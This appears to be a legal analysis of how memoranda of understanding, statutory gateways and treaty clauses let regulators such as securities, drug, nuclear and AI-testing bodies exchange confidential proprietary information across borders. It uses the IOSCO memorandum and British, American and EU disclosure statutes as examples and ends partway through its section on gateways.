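# Memoranda, statutory gateways and treaty clauses as legal bases for confidential exchange between regulators

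## What regulators share and the laws that restrict it

Regulators are public authorities that license or supervise private firms, and much of what they know comes from those firms in confidence. A drug maker files its manufacturing methods with a medicines agency, and a reactor designer files its structural calculations with a nuclear regulator. When a company sells the same product in several countries, several authorities examine it, and they often want to compare findings. Whether they may do so depends on the laws that govern each authority. Authorities have made such exchanges possible through non-binding memoranda, domestic statutes that permit disclosure abroad, and treaty clauses that bind states. AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually by agreement with the developers, now face the same choice of legal instruments.

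### Proprietary information

Proprietary information means trade secrets and other commercial information that a company gave an authority in confidence. Morten's *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) summarizes the American definition of a trade secret as information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Confidential commercial information is a wider class that includes secrets of some commercial or financial value that fall short of that definition. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 covers both kinds of information. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the federal appeals court in Washington gives "trade secret" a fairly narrow meaning under this exemption. Information that falls outside that meaning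 can still qualify as confidential commercial information.

A document that a regulator wrote can also contain a company's secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers nuclear regulators model wording for their arrangements. The definition of proprietary information in its *Guidelines for Documenting Leveraged Information* covers information "provided, created, or exchanged" under an arrangement if it contains trade secrets or other non-public commercial information. An inspection or test report containing such information would meet this definition.

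Information that a company keeps secret is often the same information that reveals a danger. Morten recounts how US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found deadly contamination in an antibiotic in 1941. The manufacturer, Winthrop, had put the tableting machines for two different drugs next to each other in one room. Winthrop had kept its manufacturing process secret from competitors, and explaining the contamination required describing part of that process. A foreign regulator considering the same drug would have wanted that information.

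### Why regulators show it to each other

Medicines regulators share information mainly because factories and patients are in different countries. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reported in *International Regulatory Cooperation* (2011) that American, European and Australian regulators compared their lists of plants due for inspection in China and other countries that make active pharmaceutical ingredients. When two agencies planned to visit the same plant, they sent one of them or went together, and used the time saved to inspect more plants. Sending one agency works only if the other can read its findings.

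Securities regulators need records held in other countries. A person who commits fraud in one country may hold the proceeds in another, under someone else's name. *Cooperative Arrangements With Foreign Regulators* (2017), a fact sheet from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists what the agency's foreign counterparts supply: records of bank and brokerage accounts, the identity of the accounts' real owners and, under a newer arrangement, auditors' working papers.

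Nuclear regulators share information to avoid repeating difficult engineering reviews. GE-Hitachi wants to build its small reactor, the BWRX-300, in several countries. In the NRC and CNSC's *Joint Report on GEH BWRX-300 Steel-Plate Composite Containment Vessel and Reactor Building* (2025), the American and Canadian nuclear regulators assessed the company's method for building the containment from steel plates and concrete, and found it acceptable under both countries' requirements. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation joined the collaboration in 2024, according to the NRC's *Collaborative Projects* page, and the IAEA records that it relied on American and Canadian work on the same construction technique in its own assessment. Officials said this saved 30% of the time in the British review, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Canada-US-UK regulatory cooperation*. They gave the figure at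 an event promoting such cooperation and did not explain how they had reached it, so it is better evidence of why regulators value sharing than of how much time it saves. An American official added at the same event that the vendor must be willing to share its proprietary information. Even a willing vendor may set limits, and the IAEA warns of cases in which the vendor wants the foreign regulator to have access to a document without owning it.

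### What the sender's law may forbid

Some American agencies told ACUS that legal restrictions on information sharing hinder their work with foreign counterparts. The restriction with the widest reach is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute in section 1905 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which applies to officers and employees of every federal department and agency. It forbids them to disclose, "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law", information they received through their official duties about a firm's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, apparatus, income, profits, losses or confidential statistics. Violators face a fine, up to one year in prison, or both, and must be removed from office or employment.

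The penalty falls on the individual official, so an agency head who approves a transfer abroad asks a member of staff to take a personal risk unless some law authorises the disclosure. The Act neither exempts foreign regulators nor singles them out, so whether a transfer to one is lawful depends on whether it is "authorized by law".

The Department of Justice considered those words in *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999). The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the country's largest housing finance institutions, wanted to share some of their proprietary data with other federal financial regulators. The Department approved because the regulator's own statute implicitly authorised the exchange. It drew support from court opinions that doubted whether the Act applies between federal agencies, and from the principle that the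 President controls all information in the executive branch. It also noted that the officials receiving the data would be subject to the Act.

Little of this reasoning applies to foreign authorities, which the Department did not address. The President does not control a foreign regulator, and its staff are not federal employees who could be punished under the Act for a leak. A closer comparison is *Interco v. FTC*, a 1979 decision that the Department cited, because state officials, like foreign ones, are outside the federal government. A federal court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give documents containing trade secrets to state attorneys general who offered reasonable assurances of confidentiality. But the court based its decision on a statute, which it read broadly.

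Morten argues that, contrary to the common view, the Act is not a general bar to disclosure. In Morten's view, most major federal regulators, including the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency, already have authority to disclose at least some trade secrets, even to the public, though Congress has withheld it from a few, notably the Federal Trade Commission. However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, stated in 2020 that federal laws generally prohibit such disclosure. If Morten is right about publication, a confidential transfer to another government should be easier to justify. But the argument relies heavily on the statutes that create regulators and give them their powers, so it gives the least support to a body that has no such statute.

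Agencies that routinely share information abroad cite a specific legal text rather than rely on arguments of this kind. The Federal Register (1995) describes a 1993 rule that allows the FDA, under stated conditions, to disclose to foreign officials certain non-public information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of products. For certain trade secrets, the FDA cites a separate provision in an act of Congress.

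### What the recipient's law may compel

The second problem arises after the information has arrived, because the foreign authority that receives it is subject to its own country's law, which may oblige it to release documents it holds. The IAEA describes a case in which the recipient must by law publish certain information that the sender may not make public. A promise of confidentiality does not remove this conflict, because it does not exempt the recipient from its own country's statutes.

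A legally enforceable demand is one that domestic law obliges the recipient to meet, such as a subpoena or a valid records request. Careful authorities draft their confidentiality commitments with such demands in mind. In its commitment to the European Union's medicines authorities, the FDA promises not to publish what they send. If a court or legislature orders it to hand the material over, the FDA promises to inform the Europeans promptly and take appropriate measures to keep the information from the public, though it does not promise to refuse the order.

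A recipient can also pass information to a third body, such as another ministry or an outside contractor, without anyone demanding it. This is a form of onward disclosure. Under the IAEA's model wording, the recipient may circulate proprietary documents within its own government, subject to conditions, but needs the sender's written consent before showing them to contractors.

### Permission to send and protection on receipt

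One kind of law permits an authority to send information it would otherwise have to keep secret, and another allows an authority to refuse to release information it has received. An authority may have only one of these powers.

In 1990, Congress amended American securities law both to let the SEC share records abroad and to protect records it receives from abroad. Section 78x of Title 15 of the U.S. Code allows the SEC to give its records to foreign persons who show a need for them and provide assurances of confidentiality. Under the next subsection, nobody can compel the SEC to disclose records it obtained from a foreign securities authority if that authority has represented in good faith that publication would violate its own law, and if the records came under a memorandum or another procedure that the SEC has authorised. This protection has exceptions for Congress and for some court orders.

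Congress did much the same for medicines in 2012, though on narrower terms, in section 379 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code. Under this section, the FDA may send trade secrets only to a government that its Commissioner has certified as having both the authority and a demonstrated ability to protect them. The FDA therefore cannot use the section to share trade secrets with a country that has no law protecting them.

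One transfer therefore requires two legal provisions, permission in the sender's country and protection in the recipient's, and an exchange in both directions requires four. A regulator with permission alone could send information freely, but its partners would have to rely on any general exemptions in its records law if they sent anything back. Such provisions also apply only to the body they name, so no agency other than the SEC can invoke section 78x to protect its own files.

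### The three instruments

A memorandum is a written arrangement between authorities that states intentions and creates no legal obligation. The FDA's commitment to the Europeans is a memorandum in this sense, since its closing paragraph disclaims any intention to create rights or obligations under international or other law. Memoranda are common, and the current list on the SEC's *Cooperative Arrangements With Foreign Regulators* page runs from an arrangement with Switzerland in 1982 to one with Peru in January 2026.

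A statutory gateway is a domestic provision that lets an authority disclose, on stated conditions, information that the law otherwise requires it to keep secret. The authority receiving the information may be covered by a protective statute, a provision of its own domestic law that lets it refuse to release what a foreign authority gave it.

Treaty clauses are confidentiality provisions in agreements that bind states under international law. Such an agreement can have any title, but the state itself, and not only one of its agencies, must have accepted an obligation.

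In practice, authorities combine these instruments. The FDA's commitment has no legal force of its own, but it cites a regulation and a statute as authority for what the FDA sends. Memoranda can also lead to legislation. According to the SEC, the multilateral memorandum that securities regulators drew up in 2002 gave countries that could not legally share information a reason to pass laws allowing it.

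### A hypothetical case

One invented case allows the instruments to be compared on the same facts. An AI institute in country A tests a model that its developer has not yet released. The institute writes a confidential report that describes the weaknesses it found and includes technical details the developer supplied in confidence, then sends the report to the AI institute in country B. No statute entitles either institute to demand information from developers, or gives it special rules for sharing or protecting what it learns.

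In country B, a journalist then files a records request for the report. A litigant suing the developer subpoenas B's institute, and a committee of the legislature demands a copy. Finally, an employee of the institute leaks the report to the press.

The journalist, the litigant and the committee act through legal channels, and if their demands are valid, B's institute must comply whatever it promised A. The developer's secrets could therefore become public even if the institute's staff behave perfectly. No law required the leak, however, and whoever was responsible did wrong. What A's institute or the developer can do about the leak depends on whether it also breached a duty that a court, a prosecutor or another state can enforce.

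Four questions apply to each instrument. Does it bind the official, the institute, the state, or nobody? How much of the promised confidentiality survives when domestic law compels disclosure? What remedy follows a breach, and who can seek it? Which form would suit an institute without statutory powers? The last question is the hardest, because the arrangements that work best in medicines and finance rest on powers that a legislature gave to one named authority.

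## Non-binding memoranda

Suppose the AI institutes of countries A and B sign a memorandum in which B's institute promises to keep secret a report that A's institute will send. The promise binds country B under international law only if the signatories intended it to. If they did not, the report's protection has to come from another source. Securities regulators have exchanged confidential records under a non-binding multilateral memorandum since 2002.

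### How international law tells a memorandum from a treaty

The International Law Commission, a group of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law, is drafting guidance on agreements that states do not intend to be binding. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reproduces their wording. Under the fourth, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on the participants' intention, and an agreement without a common intention to be bound creates no legal obligation. Participants may state their intention in the text. If they do not, lawyers have to infer it by weighing several elements together, case by case.

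The International Court of Justice has not always framed the test in terms of intention. In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* case, it looked above all at a text's actual terms and the circumstances in which the states drew it up, according to a 2025 report to the International Law Commission by its special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau. Forteau also concluded that courts do not presume either that a text is binding or that it is non-binding. In practice, the Court's approach is close to a test of intention, because a court can find intention only in documents and conduct.

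*Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994) shows that a signatory's own account of its intention may count for little. The foreign ministers had signed minutes of talks about the two countries' territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister told the Court that he had never meant to conclude a legally binding agreement, but the Court held that the minutes were such an agreement because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted.

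A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) cites *Somalia v. Kenya*, in which the International Court of Justice treated a document called a memorandum of understanding as a binding treaty. Verbs are a better clue, since treaty drafters conventionally write that a party "shall" do something, while drafters of memoranda prefer "will". But wording is only one element among several, and officials who are not lawyers often draft memoranda.

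Regulators can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating in the text that it is not legally binding. Forteau had proposed that such a statement should be "sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. The drafting committee weakened this to "normally sufficient", since other provisions might contradict the statement. Commission members discussed a clause on settling disputes as one example. They disagreed about whether a disclaimer creates a presumption that the agreement is non-binding. On either view, regulators who want a non-binding memorandum have reason to include the disclaimer and to leave out anything that would make sense only between parties with enforceable rights.

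The draft conclusions also cover agreements between government agencies, provided that the agencies "may enter into such agreements". According to Fife, a country's internal law may determine which bodies have that capacity, although some public bodies sign without authorisation. The definition excludes legal effects only "under international law", so a memorandum can still have effects in domestic law. For example, the American securities statute protects foreign records received under a memorandum.

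Documents between the same two governments can differ in legal effect, as a recent arbitration shows. Britain and Rwanda first recorded their asylum partnership in a 2022 memorandum that was not binding in international law, according to the law firm Aceris Law. After the UK Supreme Court held the policy of removing asylum seekers to Rwanda unlawful, the governments signed a binding treaty in December 2023. Rwanda later claimed at least £60 million. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Rwanda v UK Award* (2026) dealt with diplomatic notes the two sides exchanged on 13 and 14 November 2024. According to Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal*, a majority of the tribunal found that Rwanda had agreed in those notes to forgo further payments in April 2025 and April 2026. Correspondence between officials can have consequences that one side later disputes, which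 is another reason to state plainly what a document is meant to do.

The International Law Commission took up the topic in 2023 and has not finished its work. A UN funding crisis shortened its 2025 session and postponed discussion of the first draft conclusions by a year. The Commission issued the final version of its 2026 report in September, and the General Assembly recommended that states start debating it on 26 October, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page. In 2027 Forteau is due to propose a list of indicators for agreements that lack an express statement, and conclusions on the legal implications of non-binding agreements.

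Those implications could affect confidentiality. Santalova reports that Commission members were cautious about applying estoppel, which can stop a state from reversing a position that another state has relied on. If estoppel did apply, a government whose agency had obtained secrets by promising confidentiality might not be free to disown the promise. For now, a sender would be unwise to rely on estoppel.

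### The IOSCO memorandum, clause by clause

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the worldwide association of securities regulators. Its *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), which it revised in 2012, covers requests for help in enforcing securities law. A regulator can ask a foreign counterpart for bank and brokerage records, documents in the counterpart's files, or a witness's statement. The memorandum calls the regulator that receives the information the "requesting authority" and the one that sends it the "requested authority".

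In paragraph 6(a), the signatories state that they do not intend to create legally binding obligations or supersede domestic laws. A sender therefore cannot sue a recipient for breaking the memorandum, and a recipient cannot use it to justify disobeying its own country's statutes. Under paragraph 6(d), nobody other than the signatories gains any right to obtain or suppress information, or to challenge a request, so a company whose records are sent abroad cannot invoke the memorandum to keep them secret.

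Paragraph 6(b) is unusual because it makes a statement about the law instead of a promise about conduct. Each signatory represents that no domestic secrecy or blocking law should prevent it from collecting the listed information and handing it over. It may still refuse a particular request, for example if complying would violate domestic law or on grounds of public interest or essential national interest, but it must then give its reasons and consult the other authority.

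Every request must state the purpose for which the regulator wants the information. Paragraph 10 allows the recipient to use the information for that purpose and for related ends within the same general framework, such as civil enforcement, a criminal prosecution or the supervision of trading by a self-regulatory organization (a body, such as a stock exchange, that polices its own members). For any other purpose, the recipient "must" obtain the sender's consent. The disclaimer in paragraph 6(a) applies to the whole document, including this "must", which would otherwise suggest an obligation.

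The permitted uses include public enforcement proceedings, so information can become public in court without breaching the memorandum. This suits securities regulators, who exchange records largely to prove cases. It would be much less suitable for a company's trade secrets, and a body that wanted to share technical reports would have to narrow paragraph 10 before adopting it.

Under paragraph 11, signatories promise to keep requests secret and not to disclose non-public information they receive, except for the permitted uses or in response to a legally enforceable demand. A recipient facing such a demand undertakes to notify the sender before complying and to assert any available legal exemptions or privileges. It also promises to use its best efforts to protect the information.

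Notice before compliance lets the sender explain to the recipient why publication would cause harm, supply evidence that supports an exemption, or raise the matter through diplomatic channels. Paragraph 11 is clearer about notice than the FDA's commitment to the European medicines authorities, but it sets no minimum period, so a warning an hour before the handover would comply. The recipient also doesn't promise to appeal against an order or refuse it. It promises only to use existing exemptions, so the clause gives no more protection than the recipient's domestic law.

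In the hypothetical case, this clause would require B's institute to warn A's institute about the journalist's request, the litigant's subpoena and the committee's demand, and to raise any exemption that country B's law provides. If none applied, B's institute could hand over the report without breaking its promise. The employee's leak would break the promise, because no legally enforceable demand or permitted use would excuse it.

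Before a recipient passes information to a self-regulatory organization, the memorandum also requires it to ensure that the organization can and will observe the same confidentiality terms and will not use the information for competitive advantage. The last condition matters because an exchange may compete with the firms whose records it sees. A signatory may leave on 30 days' written notice, but under paragraph 16 information already obtained remains confidential.

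### What the 2016 version added

IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016) covers more intrusive forms of help. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Frequently Asked Questions* groups the main additions under the acronym ACFIT: audit papers, compelled attendance of witnesses, freezing of assets, internet records and telephone records. Regulators that lack the internet and telephone powers may sign a shorter list covering the rest. Those on the fuller list can obtain internet and telephone subscriber and connection data, but not the content of communications, except recordings that regulated firms hold.

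Some of these powers are weaker than they sound. A signatory must be able to penalise a witness who fails to appear, but need not be able to penalise one who appears and refuses to answer. A regulator that cannot freeze assets for a foreign authority need only explain its domestic law and help the authority use it.

The 2016 text sets deadlines, which the 2002 text lacks. An authority acknowledges a request within seven working days and answers an inquiry about progress within another seven. The confidentiality terms are also slightly tighter. Under the 2002 text, an authority that received a request could reveal its existence if carrying it out required this, after consulting the authority that had made it. The 2016 text calls for that authority's written consent. Whichever authority receives a legally enforceable demand for the information now has a duty to give notice of it, whereas the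 2002 clause mentioned only the authority that had requested the information.

After fourteen years with the original, IOSCO's members repeated its disclaimer of legal obligation almost word for word in the enhanced version, while extending the exchange to more sensitive material. They evidently did not see the lack of legal obligation as the main obstacle to cooperation. This is some evidence in favour of the non-binding form, although regulators may also have kept it because treaties take longer to negotiate and often need parliamentary approval.

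IOSCO's *Resolution on the Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) keeps the older memorandum in force for as long as any signatory wishes to use it, and rules out sanctions against members that do not sign the new one. In a later document, IOSCO nevertheless says it aims for all signatories to move to the enhanced version eventually. Progress has been slow. The original memorandum had 97 signatories in 2013. According to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*, the enhanced version reached 30 signatories in May 2025, when the regulators of Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined.

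### Why authorities comply without an obligation

IOSCO selects signatories whose own law already allows them to comply with its memorandum. An applicant completes a questionnaire and attaches the statutes that support its answers. A verification team of experienced enforcement officials checks this material and reports to a screening group. The chairs of IOSCO's board, its emerging markets committee and its group of signatories then decide. If they find the applicant lacks a necessary legal power, they must tell it which provision of the memorandum it cannot meet.

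IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Frequently Asked Questions* explains what a satisfactory answer to the ninth question, on confidentiality, should contain. The applicant describes the secrecy rules that apply to its staff and board members, and the administrative, criminal or employment penalties for breaking them. It explains which other domestic authorities might gain access to foreign information, for what uses, and under what confidentiality rules. It states whether it may face legally enforceable demands and what protections it could assert against them. A sender thus learns before any exchange how far the recipient's law supports paragraph 11.

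Many applicants have failed this test at first. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* gives an early count of 67 jurisdictions that IOSCO had accepted and 43 more, about two in five of those screened, that had completed verification but still had to remove legal obstacles. IOSCO lets such members declare publicly that they are seeking the missing powers. It also identifies the precise gaps in their law, which they can show to their legislatures.

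Screening is limited, however, because the reviewers check only whether an applicant's answers accurately reflect its legal authority. IOSCO also warns applicants that the reviewers are not experts in interpreting the applicants' legislation. The reviewers examine statutes rather than how staff handle files in practice, so an authority could pass with an excellent secrecy law that its prosecutors never enforce.

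Reciprocity gives a signatory a reason to keep its promises after admission. A regulator that receives records this year will probably need to ask for more next year, and IOSCO notes that in many jurisdictions an authority considers the requester's willingness to cooperate when deciding whether to help. This pressure is strongest between authorities that need each other about equally. A regulator that mostly sends information, or expects to make no further requests, has less to lose if others stop cooperating.

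The signatories also monitor one another. Any of them can complain to the others that an authority has become less willing or able to meet the terms. Under the IOSCO memorandum's procedures, responses range from giving the authority time to comply, through a full peer review and a public notice of non-compliance, to suspension or expulsion. The accused authority has a right to a hearing and can ask the board to review the decision. Because the penalties are collective, expulsion would end an authority's access to many partners at once, which cannot happen under a bilateral memorandum.

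Markets Media reported that IOSCO resolved in 2013 to put pressure on members that had not signed the memorandum. Over twelve months, it would stop them from nominating candidates for leadership positions and suspend them from its policy committees and from voting. According to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013), a law firm's note on the resolution, IOSCO's reason was that jurisdictions outside the memorandum offered potential safe havens to wrongdoers.

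These restrictions cannot explain most of the memorandum's success, because 97 authorities had already signed when IOSCO announced the restrictions. They were also aimed at authorities that refused to join, not at signatories that misused information. The number of signatories is evidence that regulators find the terms acceptable and useful, but it is weaker evidence that recipients keep information confidential. Showing that would require figures on leaks and compelled disclosures.

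### Does a non-binding promise protect anything?

A memorandum such as IOSCO's imposes no legal duty of confidentiality on the recipient. Its signatories disclaim any obligation, and under the International Law Commission's draft conclusions that statement would normally settle whether they are legally bound.

Because a non-binding memorandum creates no legal duty, neither the regulator that sent the information nor the company that owns it can generally rely on the memorandum to ask a court to stop a disclosure or award compensation for one. Expulsion from IOSCO may deter a careless regulator, but it does not make published information secret again or compensate the company.

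Information shared under a non-binding memorandum can still be legally protected in the recipient's hands, because the recipient's own secrecy law can impose a duty of confidentiality. A securities regulator's employees are usually subject to such a law whether or not a memorandum exists. An official who leaks a foreign regulator's file may face dismissal or prosecution under that law, and the regulator may be able to cite it to refuse a records request. IOSCO's screening exists largely to confirm that such a law exists.

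On this view, the memorandum is still useful. It limits the purposes for which a recipient may use the information, which a general secrecy law may not do. It provides for the recipient to warn the sender before a compelled disclosure. In some countries it also triggers a statutory protection that would not otherwise apply. Because the signatories have described their laws to one another, a sender can judge the risk of a particular transfer instead of relying on good faith.

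The reply has three weaknesses. A legislature can amend the secrecy law without consulting any foreign authority, although signatories should then update their answers and consult one another. The recipient's own prosecutors and courts enforce the law, so the sender has to trust them to act against their own country's officials. Most importantly, the reply works only where a suitable secrecy law exists. B's institute has no statute of its own, so it could point IOSCO's screeners only to whatever general rules cover civil servants and public records in country B. If those rules were weak, the sceptic would be right about B's institute, even if it adopted IOSCO's confidentiality clause.

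## Statutory gateways

A statutory gateway is an exception that the legislature has made to the secrecy law restricting what a regulator can send abroad. The same law protects the files that the regulator receives from abroad.

Most gateways have six parts: a general duty of secrecy, an exception to that duty, eligible recipients, permitted purposes, some test of the recipient's safeguards, and limits on onward disclosure.

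Legislatures define these parts differently, as four examples show. Sections 348 and 349 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 cover what financial regulators learn about firms. Britain's Enterprise Act 2002 covers competition and consumer protection. Section 708(c) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2012, covers sending drug makers' trade secrets abroad. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive governs the supervision of banks.

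### The duty of secrecy and its exception

Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids "primary recipients" from disclosing confidential information without consent. Primary recipients include the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England (whose Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA, supervises banks and insurers), the Secretary of State, their present and former employees, and the contractors and experts who work for them. The section also binds anyone who obtains the information from a primary recipient, directly or through others.

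Consent must come from the person who supplied the information and, if different, from the person it concerns. If a bank gives the FCA a file about a borrower, both the bank and the borrower must consent. Information is confidential if it relates to someone's business or other affairs and a primary recipient received it for functions under the Act. Information that a firm volunteers gets the same protection as information it was legally required to supply. The duty does not cover information that has lawfully become public, or a summary from which nobody could work out facts about a particular person, so a regulator can share industry-wide findings without using a gateway.

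Section 349 of the same Act, in *Part XXIII Public Record, Disclosure of Information and Co-operation*, lifts the duty if the disclosure helps someone carry out a public function and Treasury regulations permit it. Public functions include similar functions under foreign law, so the exception can cover disclosures to foreign regulators. Because the details are in regulations, the government can add a recipient or tighten a condition without a new Act.

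Part 9 of the Enterprise Act similarly restricts the disclosure of certain information that public authorities hold about individuals and businesses, and then lists exceptions. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced section 243, the exception for foreign authorities, with sections 243A to 243F. The current version of section 243A dates from 1 January 2025, according to Better Regulation's *Overseas disclosures for both overseas and domestic purposes*, so older accounts of section 243 describe repealed law.

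In American drug law, the same statute prohibits revealing trade secrets and provides an exception in section 708(c). The EU directive imposes professional secrecy on bank supervisors in Article 53, and Article 55 lets them exchange information with authorities outside the EU on certain conditions.

### Recipients and purposes

Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001*, whether a body may receive information depends partly on its purpose. A schedule lists recipients and the functions for which each may receive information. The original regulations, for example, listed foreign central banks for their work as monetary authorities and overseers of payment systems.

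The British regulator can send some information covered by rules of EU origin to certain overseas authorities only if, in addition to an entry in the schedule, it meets a further condition. One such condition is a cooperation agreement of a kind described in the EU's financial directives, including Article 55 of the Capital Requirements Directive. Although Britain has left the EU, the regulations still refer to these directives and treat their requirements on member states as requirements on the United Kingdom. The FCA's *Agreements with overseas regulators* notes that certain regulatory frameworks require memoranda, so a memorandum can be a legal precondition for sending information even though it has no legal force of its own.

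The regulations also contain a broader permission, which allows a regulator to disclose confidential information to any person in order to carry out its own public functions, according to Better Regulation's *Disclosure by and to the regulators, the Secretary of State and the Treasury*. This is useful when the FCA needs help, because it may have to reveal part of a case to a foreign regulator before that regulator can find the missing records. In the original version, this permission did not override the restrictions in EU directives.

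Under the Enterprise Act, a British authority may disclose information to any body outside the United Kingdom that appears to it to exercise public functions of the right kind. The Act has no schedule of foreign recipients, but it limits the purposes of disclosure to civil enforcement of competition, consumer and similar laws, the investigation and prosecution of crime, and decisions about whether to begin or end such cases.

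Within those purposes, the Act provides three routes. Section 243A applies if the disclosure would help both the British authority and the foreign one, and section 243B if it would help only the foreign one. Section 243C covers disclosures under a cooperation arrangement that the Secretary of State has designated in regulations. The first two routes exclude some information, including what an authority obtained in a market investigation. The Secretary of State can also block a disclosure under either route if Britain or another country would be a more appropriate place for the investigation or proceedings.

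Section 708(c) is much narrower. It allows the FDA to send trade secrets to a foreign government in only two situations. The first is when the information concerns the inspection of a facility. The foreign government must have its own authority to obtain the information, or the FDA must reasonably believe that it does, and the government may use the information only for civil regulatory purposes. The second is when the FDA shares information as part of an investigation, or to warn the foreign government that it may need to investigate. In that case, the FDA must have reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health.

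Because of these limits, section 708(c) does not permit a general exchange of drug applications. Two agencies that wanted to compare their reviews of a new medicine would need another legal basis for sharing any trade secrets in the file, most obviously the company's consent. The FDA's regulation on foreign disclosures, as printed by the US Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2015), bars the agency from giving foreign officials trade secrets about manufacturing methods without the submitter's express written authorization. It makes an exception for visiting foreign scientists, who may see such secrets under certain conditions when a joint review or training requires it.

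### How the law tests a recipient's safeguards

The legislature in the sending regulator's country cannot change foreign secrecy law, but it can make disclosure depend on how well that law protects the information. The four provisions and the British disclosure regulations all do this, some more strictly than others.

| Gateway | Who judges the recipient | Standard | If the recipient falls short |
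|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Act, sections 243A and 243B | The authority that holds the information | Protection that corresponds or is substantially similar to that in the UK | The authority must consider this but may still disclose |
| Enterprise Act, section 243C | The Secretary of State | The same | The Secretary of State may not designate the arrangement |
| Section 708(c) | The Commissioner of Food and Drugs | Authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secrets | The FDA may not use this gateway |
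| Capital Requirements Directive, Article 55 | EU supervisors, with guidance from the European Banking Authority | Professional secrecy at least equivalent to the EU's | The supervisors may not conclude a cooperation agreement |
| British regulations, information about handling bank failures | The Bank of England | Restrictions at least equivalent to the Bank's own | The Bank may not use this condition |

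The strictness of the Enterprise Act test depends on the route. An official deciding on a single disclosure weighs the recipient's safeguards alongside other considerations. If the disclosure would help only the foreign authority, the official also considers how serious the matter is and whether the other country would give similar help in return. A designated arrangement may cover many later disclosures, which is a good reason to make adequate safeguards an absolute condition.

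Of these tests, only the American one expressly requires a "demonstrated" ability. A country with an excellent new secrecy statute but no record of applying it might satisfy a test of equivalent law and still fail the American test. The British test is closer to the American one than the EU's is, because the Enterprise Act refers to the foreign country's "law and practice".

Article 55 of the EU directive (Title VII, *Prudential Supervision*) permits a cooperation agreement only if there is a guarantee that the recipient will comply with secrecy requirements at least equivalent to those in Article 53. The exchange must also serve supervisory tasks. The European Banking Authority (EBA) publishes assessments for all national supervisors so that each does not have to study every foreign banking statute. National supervisors must make every effort to comply with the EBA's guidelines and must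 give reasons if they do not.

EBA (2025) confirms that the secrecy regimes of the UK's FCA and PRA, China's National Financial Regulatory Administration and Peru's financial supervisor are equivalent under several EU laws, including the Capital Requirements Directive. Such different countries can be included because the test concerns the confidentiality regime that applies to a particular authority and does not require the country's whole legal system to resemble the EU's. A finding of equivalence does not commit anyone to share information, since EBA (2025) leaves open whether supervisors need a cooperation arrangement with the authority.

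In a related exercise, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) assessed the FCA and PRA under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which deals with technology risks in finance. They applied four principles, covering the meaning of confidential information, the duty of professional secrecy, the use of the information, and restrictions on disclosing it. They also considered sanctions for breaches. ESAs (2026) matches each principle to particular British provisions, mainly sections 348 and 349 and the disclosure regulations, and judges both regulators equivalent. The assessors also cited the FCA's staff handbook and the Bank of England's code of conduct.

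Britain's gateway therefore helps its regulators receive information as well as send it. A foreign supervisor can see from section 348 that the FCA's staff have a duty of secrecy, and from section 349 when the FCA may depart from it.

One careful equivalence assessment can support many later transfers, but it can become outdated. The EBA had to revise its entry for Serbia because the country had replaced three articles of its banking law. The EBA held no public consultation on the guidelines, reasoning that they affect only relations between authorities and have no direct impact on financial institutions. The guidelines do not directly affect the institutions' regulatory duties, but supervisors will send the institutions' confidential information abroad.

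### Limits on use and onward disclosure

The Enterprise Act sets detailed limits on how a recipient may use or pass on information after a transfer. Suppose a British authority sends a foreign consumer agency a file about a fraudulent subscription scheme, solely to help with that agency's investigation. Under section 243D, the agency may use the file only for that function and that case. It needs the British authority's consent to use the file in a different consumer case or to pass it to another body for such a purpose. The section gives the British authority no power to consent to a use, such as collecting tax, that falls outside the permitted purposes.

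Before consenting, the British authority must consider the foreign country's safeguards, as it did before the original disclosure. Section 243D does not apply to designated arrangements under section 243C. For those, the Secretary of State must consider in advance whether the arrangement itself restricts other uses and further disclosure.

The British financial regulations also protect some information received from foreign regulators. If a foreign regulator supplied certain information about financial markets under a cooperation agreement and said that the recipient must not disclose it, the British regulator needs the foreign regulator's express consent before passing it to most of the recipients in the schedule. The foreign regulator can therefore rely on British law, and not only on a promise, to control some onward disclosure.

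### Why many gateways require a written undertaking

Section 243D states what an "overseas public authority" must not do, but in practice a consumer agency in another country follows its own country's law, and a British court would have great difficulty enforcing the section against it. The drafters evidently recognised part of this problem, because subsection (8) provides that the section does not prevent a use or disclosure that the foreign authority's own law requires.

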